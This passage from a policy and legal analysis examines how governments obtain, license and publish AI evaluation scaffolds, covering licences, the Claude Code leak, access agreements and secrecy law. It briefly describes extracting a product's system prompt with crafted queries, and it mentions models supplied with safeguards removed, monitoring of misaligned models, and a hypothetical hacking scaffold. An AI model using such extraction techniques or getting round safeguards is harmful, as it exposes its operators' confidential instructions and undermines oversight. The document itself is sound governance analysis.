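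Negotiation also affects how long access lasts. Anthropic can end its ordinary commercial contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Under the agency version, it needs a breach to do so, but one possible breach is the reseller's failure to pay Anthropic, which the agency does not control. A British or European body that accepted the ordinary terms would be in a still weaker position, because Irish law would govern the contract and an arbitrator in Dublin would decide disputes.

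### The exposure of Claude Code's source

Anthropic's licence was meant to protect the source code of Claude Code, but anyone could briefly download it after a routine release on 31 March 2026. *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (heise online, 2026) reports that the release included a source map, a debugging file that links a program's published form to its original code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou pointed out the file, and a complete copy of the code soon appeared on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Anthropic said this was a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach", according to Gizchina's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code Source*.

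Anthropic responded to the Claude Code leak with copyright takedowns. US law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing copies, usually without going to court. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that GitHub first applied the request to a network of about 8,100 repositories (code collections). Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies. The code had already spread, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes a rewrite called Claw-Code.

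The leak does not give a public body permission to run or copy the code. Copyright does not depend on secrecy, and Anthropic did not grant a licence by making a mistake. OpenClaude (2026), a project built on the code, acknowledges in its licence notice that the original is still Anthropic's proprietary software. It offers only its contributors' own changes under the MIT licence, "where legally permissible". A government that downloaded OpenClaude would have permission to use the additions but not the program they depend on.

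The leak probably weakened Anthropic's trade secrets, because it is hard to argue that a prompt or memory technique is still secret once thousands of people have read it. Anthropic's commercial terms also do not require confidentiality for information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient. An evaluator could therefore learn a general method from public discussion of the leak and write its own version. The safest way is for one team to describe what the method does and for another, which has never seen the code, to write the new program. A team that works with the leaked files open will find it much harder to show that it copied only ideas. An evaluator that is an Anthropic customer is also still bound by its promise not to duplicate the services.

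Under US federal law, a copyright owner cannot get a court order to stop the government from using its work and can only sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. CAISI could in principle copy Anthropic's leaked code and leave the company to claim payment. This rule predates the leak, which only made a copy available. Using the code this way might also make it harder for CAISI to negotiate its next agreement with a developer, and it depends on these voluntary agreements. The British government has a similar power to use patents but no general one for copyright.

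### Hidden prompts as trade secrets

A user can sometimes get an AI product to print its system prompt, the part of the scaffold that contains its maker's standing instructions, just by asking the right questions. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had used a medical professional's credentials to get in and then tried to extract the system prompt with carefully worded requests. It argued that the prompt was a trade secret and that Pathway had broken OpenEvidence's terms of use.

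The case raised two questions that matter to evaluators: whether a company has taken reasonable steps to protect a prompt that users can extract by querying its product, and whether extracting it that way is improper. US trade secret law generally allows people to reverse engineer a product they obtained honestly, but not to get secrets by deception. The alleged use of someone else's credentials therefore made OpenEvidence's case stronger than it would have been against a customer using its own account.

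The case does not appear to have produced a ruling on either question, so it remains uncertain whether system prompts qualify as trade secrets. A government tester that signs up under its own name and happens to see a prompt has a much better defence under trade secret law than Pathway did, but it may have no defence in contract if it agreed not to look for underlying components. An evaluator that expects to see hidden prompts should get permission to keep them in its records, since it may need them later to explain a score.

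### What governments get when they buy a tool

When a US agency buys an existing scaffold, it normally gets the vendor's ordinary licence, if that licence is consistent with federal law. OpenAI's agency agreement classifies its services as commercial computer software, citing section 12.212 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US procurement rules. The government then receives "only those rights as are granted to all other Customers". Paying with public money does not entitle an agency to obtain the source code, modify the scaffold or send a copy to an ally.

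A government is in a better position when it pays for new software. Its contract can give it data rights, which are rights to use, copy, change and pass on software or data. Under the usual American clause for civilian contracts, the government gets unlimited rights in what the contractor first produces for it. However, if the agency lets the contractor claim copyright in software, the government can still copy and adapt the program but cannot distribute it to the public. An evaluator that plans to publish its scaffold should therefore refuse a contractor's request to claim copyright, or at least make publication a condition of granting it.

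Under defence contracts, the government's rights to software depend more on who paid for its development. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights. If the cost was shared, the government and others working for it can use the software for government purposes, but for a period the government cannot release it for commercial use. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower.

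These rules matter because most contractors build on existing software. Suppose a security firm already has a general agent, and a government agency pays it to add tools and prompts for chemistry. The agency may get unlimited rights in the additions while the firm keeps control of the loop that runs them. The agency could then send the chemistry tools to Britain, but British testers would lack the loop needed to run them. To avoid this, the agency has to ask for a list of the firm's existing components before signing and negotiate a licence for any that the new work needs.

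British government contract templates similarly distinguish what a supplier brings from what it creates under the contract. In the short-form template, each side keeps its existing rights and the buyer owns the new material. Longer templates offer other options, including one where the supplier owns the new material and the government takes a licence. The supplier can then sell the tool elsewhere, which may lower its price, but the licence has to be wide enough to cover testers in other departments and countries.

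In July 2025, the EU AI Office issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help on AI safety. Five of its six lots covered risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents. The European Commission's standard service contract gives the EU ownership of the results and a licence to any earlier material built into them. On those terms, the AI Office could reuse a commissioned scaffold after the supplier's contract ended and give it to a different contractor to maintain. The supplier would still own any existing agent it had built into the scaffold, so the office could share that part only as far as the licence allowed.

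An evaluator needs more than code from a contractor. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that interpreting a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed. Of the arrangements the paper compares, working with a contractor makes oversight easier, while a grant gives the outside group more freedom to experiment but the funder less control over quality. A government that funds a test through a grant may therefore own little of it and know little about the choices behind it. It can learn more about those choices by requiring the group to hand over its development records, including records of failed elicitation methods.

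### When a developer owns the test questions

Companies also commission tests, and they can acquire rights that readers of the scores do not know about. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

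Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and accepted that it should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that it was holding back a separate set to check for this. Without knowing who held the answers, readers could not judge how much weight to give o3's score, and they had little way to check a verbal promise. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was false.

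If a developer owns a test's questions, a public evaluator may need the developer's permission to run the full set on a rival's model or show them to another government. The evaluator may also have no right to publish a question that turns out to be faulty. A public body that adopts an outside benchmark should find out who paid for it, who has the answers, and whether the maker is free to disclose these facts.

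## How governments obtain access: agreements and legal powers

A commercial licence covers products that a company already sells. To test an unreleased model, or to use elicitation tools a developer keeps to itself, a public evaluator needs a separate agreement or a law that compels access. The United States and Britain rely on agreements, and the EU also has legal powers. Most of these arrangements deal with the model and cover scaffolds vaguely or not at all. Hardly any could give an evaluator access to a scaffold that belongs to a company other than the model's developer.

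### What access can include

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into model access, model information and the time evaluators get.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word fragment, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and change all the internals.

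Model information covers training data, deployment settings, the company's own tests and its safeguards. For each subject, Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. Deployment settings include scaffolds. With minimal disclosure, the company tells evaluators which tools, permissions and scaffolds the deployed model has. Only with comprehensive disclosure does it explain how the scaffold works, including how it builds prompts and runs the loop. The paper reserves this explanation for the top level because the details are commercially valuable and could help attackers.

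A missing scaffold matters more when the evaluation period is short. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with two months might have built a reasonable substitute for Anthropic's own tools.

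Treating the scaffold as information overlooks that an evaluator with a full description, rather than a working copy, still has to write the software before testing. The difference also matters legally, because access rules tend to cover either the model or documents about it, and a working scaffold is neither.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to evaluate them.

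Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

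Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators then do not have to bypass the safeguards themselves, which OpenAI's standard terms prohibit. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and staff from other parts of government may take part.

Neither announcement mentions scaffolds, ownership of test tools or a company's right to review reports. The developers may well share elicitation advice or software, but the public terms do not show that they have to.

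The legal form of the renegotiated agreements is also unclear. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding but refers to the 2026 ones only as agreements. The 2026 agreements could be cooperative research and development agreements, contracts that US law provides for joint work between federal laboratories and outside partners. NIST has used these contracts for other AI work, including its consortium on AI safety.

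A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend and creates few enforceable duties. A cooperative research agreement would protect a scaffold better. The governing statute bars the government from disclosing trade secrets that a partner supplies during the work. The laboratory can also keep some jointly produced results confidential for up to five years, if they would have counted as trade secrets had the partner supplied them. A developer might therefore be more willing to lend its scaffold, but CAISI could end up withholding findings that its own staff produced.

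Voluntary access also depends on companies trusting the people they deal with, and CAISI's leadership has been unstable. ABC News reports that one director lost the job within days in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months. Former officials said a White House office had since asked staff to report to it informally. A developer that lends CAISI a private tool may want to know who else in government will see it.

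### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

President Trump added a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under Section 3, agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a category based on advanced hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

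The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. For example, a use restriction might permit hacking tests but forbid adapting the developer's tools for another model, and a nondisclosure rule might prevent the evaluator from naming the scaffold in a report. Section 3 also rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or approval before release.

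The order refers only to models, so a developer could comply by providing an API connection without a scaffold, leaving the government to write its own. The time limit makes writing one harder, because 30 calendar days is about 20 working days, the minimum for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

Some of the secrecy in the order protects the government's methods. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the order covers. If that process includes a scaffold, developers may be unable to see how the government got its score. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives nobody a right to them.

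The White House finished the framework by early August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that it covered tests of hacking ability, and that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. Semafor reported that the administration previewed the framework to selected technology companies. The framework is not classified, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released it.

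Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the participants' names and the terms of participation, and expressly excludes the classified benchmarks. The first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. The Information reports that the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit later that month, before refusing in November to hand over key documents. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes requests for developers' scaffolds or allows evaluators to keep a scaffold to repeat a test.

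In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will work with an independent external auditor to assess its internal controls. An auditor might get to examine a developer's scaffold, but that would not give CAISI a copy.

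### Britain's voluntary arrangements

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, a scaffold or information about either. It gets access through voluntary arrangements with developers. The British government's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025, set out shared aims without creating legal duties. Developers can therefore refuse the institute's requests for elicitation software or for the technical discussions described in its early lessons.

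Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence, but Britain still has no such law.

Legal powers would let the institute get access even if a developer changed its mind or a new competitor never agreed to testing. They might also make developers more guarded, because anything their engineers told the institute could later become evidence against the company. The institute could lose useful advice even as it gained the right to documents. How much it lost would depend on the law's design. Parliament could, for example, give enforcement to a different body and let the institute keep its research role.

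Even a strong law would do little for elicitation if it covered only "access to models". To remove the limit on scaffolds, Parliament would have to extend the law to the software and settings that developers use in their own capability tests, and say whether the institute could keep copies.

### The EU's power to demand access

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

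The AI Office will probably start with an informal exchange, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. A formal demand has to include its legal basis, purpose and deadline. For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

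Trade secrets do not fall outside these powers. The Act instead requires officials to keep them confidential, and it specifically mentions source code.

The Commission can probably use Article 91 to obtain a description of a developer's scaffold. For models with systemic risk, the required documentation covers how the company evaluates and attacks its own model and, where relevant, how the software components fit together. The Commission could also request the prompts and settings used to produce a particular score as additional information, but it would have to show that it needed them to assess compliance. This should be easiest if the company cited that score as evidence of safety.

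It is less clear whether Article 92 covers a working scaffold. The article grants access to "the model", and a developer could argue that "source code" therefore means only the model's own code. The Commission could reply that an evaluation without the tools needed to draw out the model's abilities would defeat the article's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question.

Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules that set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and these rules are the obvious place to deal with scaffolds. Separate rules from March 2025 created the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The March 2025 rules help decide when an evaluation happens but do not give the panel a right to elicitation software.

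The AI Office also supervises some AI systems whose developer built the underlying model. This supervision might cover a finished product such as Codex, to the extent that the Act places duties on that product. An internal scaffold that a developer uses only for tests fits this category less easily.

### Elicitation under the code of practice

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act, and its rules on elicitation are more specific than the Act's. Companies that sign the safety chapter have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, expressly including scaffolding, in their evaluations. This elicitation has to match what relevant attackers could do and the tools that people are likely to use with the model. The companies' reports to the AI Office have to explain how they elicited the model's capabilities.

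A signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them appropriate access, information and time. This does not apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code does not define these in detail.

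Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. The first combines black-box access with minimal information, the second grey-box access with substantial information, and the third white-box access with comprehensive information. Only the third includes the scaffold's architecture. On this reading, a developer could meet the "state of the art" standard without explaining how its scaffold works.

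The levels are the paper's interpretation, and the AI Office could take a stricter view. It could argue that access is not appropriate if evaluators cannot come close to the elicitation the code requires of the developer. This argument would not require extending the AI Office's powers to new companies, because it concerns software the developer already holds.

### American bills and orders

Congress has considered compulsory testing but has not passed a law requiring it for advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, outlines security testing of frontier models.

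The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would have to provide code, training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software through which the system runs. That software could plausibly include a developer's scaffold. The duty would apply to developers, so it would probably not cover a security firm that sold a scaffold for other companies' models.

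The executive branch has sometimes used existing laws to compel AI developers to act. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents wide powers over industry, to require developers to report on safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

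Export controls let the government stop a release, but they do not entitle it to a scaffold. They can still put pressure on developers to grant access voluntarily, because a developer that has seen the government suspend a rival's models has a reason to offer more in the next negotiation, whether or not its agreement requires it.

### Scaffolds that belong to another company

Every compulsory route above applies to the company that builds the model. If the best scaffold for a hacking test belongs to another firm, such as XBOW, the evaluator usually has to buy a licence or negotiate access. The table shows how far each route extends.

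| Route | Developer's own scaffold | Scaffold owned by another company |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Only if the undisclosed terms include it or the developer offers it | Only if the owner agrees |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned in the order; the framework's terms are unknown | Not mentioned in the order; the framework's terms are unknown |
| British arrangements | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the owner agrees |
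| EU AI Act | Information about it, probably; a working copy, unclear | Only material that the model provider holds |
| EU code of practice | The developer has to elicit well and report how; its duty to share the tool is unclear | No duty on the owner |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, if passed | Probably | Probably not |

According to NIST, CAISI's mandate includes voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. A security firm that tests models could sign one and lend CAISI its scaffold. The agreement would also need to cover the model's developer if the scaffold's logs would reveal details of an unreleased model.

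A developer may also hold a copy of someone else's scaffold under licence. The licence would probably forbid the developer from sharing the software with a government voluntarily. Confidentiality agreements often make an exception for disclosures required by law, so the EU could use a formal demand to obtain material that the developer could not share voluntarily. Such a demand might let the AI Office learn how the developer used the scaffold, but the Office would still need the right to run the software in its own tests.

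### Few documented cases of a missing scaffold

There is little public evidence that a government evaluator has asked for a developer's scaffold and failed to get it. The closest documented cases involve short deadlines or tools that did not suit the model. When American and British government testers evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, the American team found that the model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The team adjusted its agent's prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might perform better. OpenAI's engineers might have helped the team get better performance from the model, but the episode is not evidence that they refused to.

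The lack of recorded refusals is weak evidence that the problem is rare. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has reason not to complain in public, and it may have promised to keep negotiations confidential. CAISI has also stopped publishing on leading models. But evaluators may seldom ask for companies' scaffolds. UK AISI builds its own agents, and METR found no clear advantage for commercial coding tools over its general scaffolds. The case for new powers to obtain scaffolds therefore rests mostly on the capabilities a better tool might reveal, especially in hacking, rather than on a record of failed tests.

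### The dispute over voluntary terms

Companies have practical reasons to prefer voluntary agreements, which let them decide who sees a tool, where it runs and when access ends. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that protecting sensitive material takes staff time. The Congressional Research Service notes that government systems that collect such material could also become targets for attackers. CAISI's experience supports the companies' preference to some extent, since it has obtained unreleased models with safeguards removed even though no law required companies to provide them.

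Critics argue that voluntary testing fails when the government most needs it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models or the review is too short. A developer that suspects its scaffold would reveal a dangerous ability has the most to lose by sharing that scaffold. The terms of testing are also secret, so Congress cannot tell whether evaluators lack powers they need. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that policymakers need the full framework while they work on legislation.

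The critics have the better argument on publishing the terms. The White House could disclose whether evaluators may request, keep and rerun scaffolds without revealing any company's code. The companies have a stronger point about compulsion, because a law can require them to hand over documents and software but cannot easily make them give the candid advice that makes a scaffold work well. That is a reason to keep voluntary cooperation, but alongside a legal power that gives the evaluator recourse when a company refuses. The companies that signed the September accord have accepted that turning its commitments into law may make sense over time.

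The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes outside assessment by federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres work mainly for the government, under agreements that restrict other work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal procurement rules already allow them unusual access to suppliers' proprietary data and limit their competition with private firms. A security firm might therefore lend its scaffold to such a centre more readily than to a commercial evaluator, although under a voluntary scheme it could still refuse.

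## What public evaluators may publish

When a company gives a government its scaffold, or a description of one, secrecy law limits what officials may do with that material. The evaluator may also have agreed to let the company read its report before release. A government can also order its own evaluator not to publish. A company can waive its secrecy and its right to read the report, but it cannot lift a government's order.

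### Company secrets in American hands

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority. A convicted employee loses their job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. A CAISI researcher who leaves a developer's confidential prompts in a published appendix therefore risks prosecution. The government may also owe the owner compensation if it reveals a trade secret it promised to keep, under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

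The Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else. For decades, courts generally asked whether release would cause the owner substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual stores took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private, has in fact done so, and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm. A developer therefore no longer has to persuade a judge that a rival could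 profit from reading its prompts.

Exemption 4 normally does not cover prompts that CAISI's own staff write, because CAISI did not obtain them from anyone. However, CAISI can protect some results of a cooperative research agreement for five years, and these can include prompts its staff write. Most scaffolds would stop being useful before then. The statute permits this protection but doesn't require it, so CAISI could specify in the agreement which results it will publish immediately.

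### A request for a scaffold's prompts

Suppose CAISI tests a model with a scaffold borrowed from the model's developer, and a journalist asks for the scaffold's prompts. CAISI would follow roughly these steps.

1. CAISI searches its records. If the developer ran the scaffold on its own servers and sent back only scores, CAISI may have no prompts to release. If CAISI kept full transcripts, it may hold the prompts without ever having asked for them.
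2. It separates the developer's prompts from its own. Its own are normally outside Exemption 4, unless they would reveal what the developer supplied. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), an appeals court let the aviation regulator withhold some of its own comments on Boeing's 737 MAX for this reason.
3. It notifies the developer. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to give a company the chance to object before they release its confidential information.
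4. It asks whether the prompts are commercial. Prompts that a company wrote for a product, or for testing one, almost certainly are.
5. It asks whether the developer keeps them private. The prompts in OpenAI's Codex CLI would fail here because anyone can read them. Claude Code's are harder. Anthropic still treats its code as private, but a journalist who could point to the same text in public would have a good argument for release.
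6. It looks for an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in the testing agreement would supply one. The Supreme Court left open whether information can qualify without one.
7. It considers harm. Since 2016, an agency has had to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits the release. Courts have differed on how this applies to Exemption 4, partly because the Trade Secrets Act may itself be such a prohibition.
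8. It releases whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt text.

The journalist would probably not get the developer's prompts, but CAISI might still have to release its own prompts, the token budget, the number of attempts allowed and the scores. The journalist can appeal and then sue, in which case CAISI would have to justify each deletion in court. A developer that thinks CAISI is about to release too much can also sue, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

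None of these steps depends on whether the prompts are dangerous, so American law protects a harmless commercial prompt more readily than a dangerous one written by the government. Suppose CAISI's staff wrote a scaffold that is very good at breaking into computers. No company owns it, so Exemption 4 does not apply, and the Act has no general exemption for unclassified information that could help criminals. Agencies used to stretch Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold such material, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stored at a naval base. To withhold the scaffold, CAISI would need to classify it, find another statute that protects it, or argue that it falls under the exemption for law enforcement records.

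### British and EU secrecy rules

UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to its records. Section 41 exempts information that the department obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The exemption has no separate public interest test, but a strong public interest in disclosure can defeat the claim of breach itself.

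Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Under this section, the department can withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A developer's scaffold would probably qualify under both sections. The agreement that governs its use might not qualify under section 41, because both parties wrote it. A tribunal took that view of an airport's contract with Ryanair in *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006). This matters because readers could learn from a testing agreement whether the developer was allowed to edit the results.

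Britain also has an exemption better suited to dangerous tools than any in the American Act. Section 31 covers information whose release would be likely to prejudice the prevention of crime, whoever wrote it. UK AISI could use it to withhold a hacking scaffold its own staff built, subject to the public interest test.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, classified information, and public and national security. This duty would also cover outside experts who help with an evaluation. The article preserves the authorities' ability to issue warnings, so a company's trade secrets would not stop the AI Office from announcing that a model was dangerous.

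Article 78 could also make evaluations harder to reproduce. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A developer could argue that the AI Office should delete a borrowed scaffold when an evaluation ends. The Office would have a better case for keeping it if it had named later checks and comparisons as part of the purpose in its original request.

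Members of the public must request the AI Office's documents under the EU's general access rules. These rules protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure, and a company may have to be specific about the harm it fears. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court of Justice let a regulator release a clinical study report because the company had not shown concretely how this would harm it. American companies have had a lighter burden since *Argus Leader*.

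| Reason for withholding | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's commercial secret | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Sections 41 and 43 | Article 78 and the commercial-interest exception |
| Risk of misuse, where the evaluator wrote the tool | No general exemption for unclassified material | Section 31, subject to the public interest | Public-security exception, if the danger is serious enough |
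| National security | Exemption 1, if officials have properly classified the material | Section 24, subject to the public interest; a secrecy marking is not enough alone | Public-security exception; Article 78 also protects classified information |

### How publication review works

Secrecy law mainly protects information a company supplied, and the score from a public evaluator's own test is usually the evaluator's information. A company that wants a say over the score, or over how the report describes its tool, needs a contract. That contract can include publication review, which is the right to read a report before release and ask for changes or redactions.

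A company's right to review a report before publication can be narrow or wide. The company might have ten days to point out factual errors and mark its trade secrets, after which the evaluator decides what to remove. Or the evaluator might need the company's written approval for the whole report, with no deadline, which lets the company stop publication without giving a reason. Contracts also differ on whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts. If it may not, readers can mistake a heavily cut report for a complete one.

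Review can help capability elicitation because a tool's owner may notice that the evaluator set it up wrongly. An owner might have spotted METR's scoring error sooner, for example. But a developer has more reason to challenge a finding that its model is dangerous than to mention a setting that would have raised a reassuringly low score. A developer that wants its model to win a coding comparison has the opposite incentive. An evaluator that grants a review should therefore ask the developer whether it knows of a better setup, and record the answer.

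### The dispute over private evaluators' reports

Nonprofits and companies that assess AI developers have disclosed far more about publication terms than governments have. These terms became controversial in the autumn of 2026 because developers had begun to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company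 employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control in the talks until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to the work need its review and approval until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to sign off on entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers about any large cuts.

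Apollo Research announced its terms with OpenAI in November, when it began a four-month assessment with a team of six. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

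Another term lets Apollo publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The same term would be awkward for a public evaluator, because much of the know-how behind a scaffold comes from talking to the engineers who built it. Suppose an engineer remarks that a memory setting doubles the model's score on long tasks. The evaluator could publish this after testing the setting itself, but if its access ended before it could run the test, it would need the developer to confirm the remark.

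### What redaction does to a report

Evaluators can sometimes publish their conclusions without much of the supporting evidence. METR, for example, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

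The cuts did less damage to a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. It described every redaction important to those conclusions. The same contract terms can therefore produce quite different reports, depending on how much of the evidence is secret.

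An earlier METR review, from October 2026, shows that redaction can also hide the reasons for a less favourable judgment. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. But it told readers that examples left out of the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not judge whether the examples justified that view.

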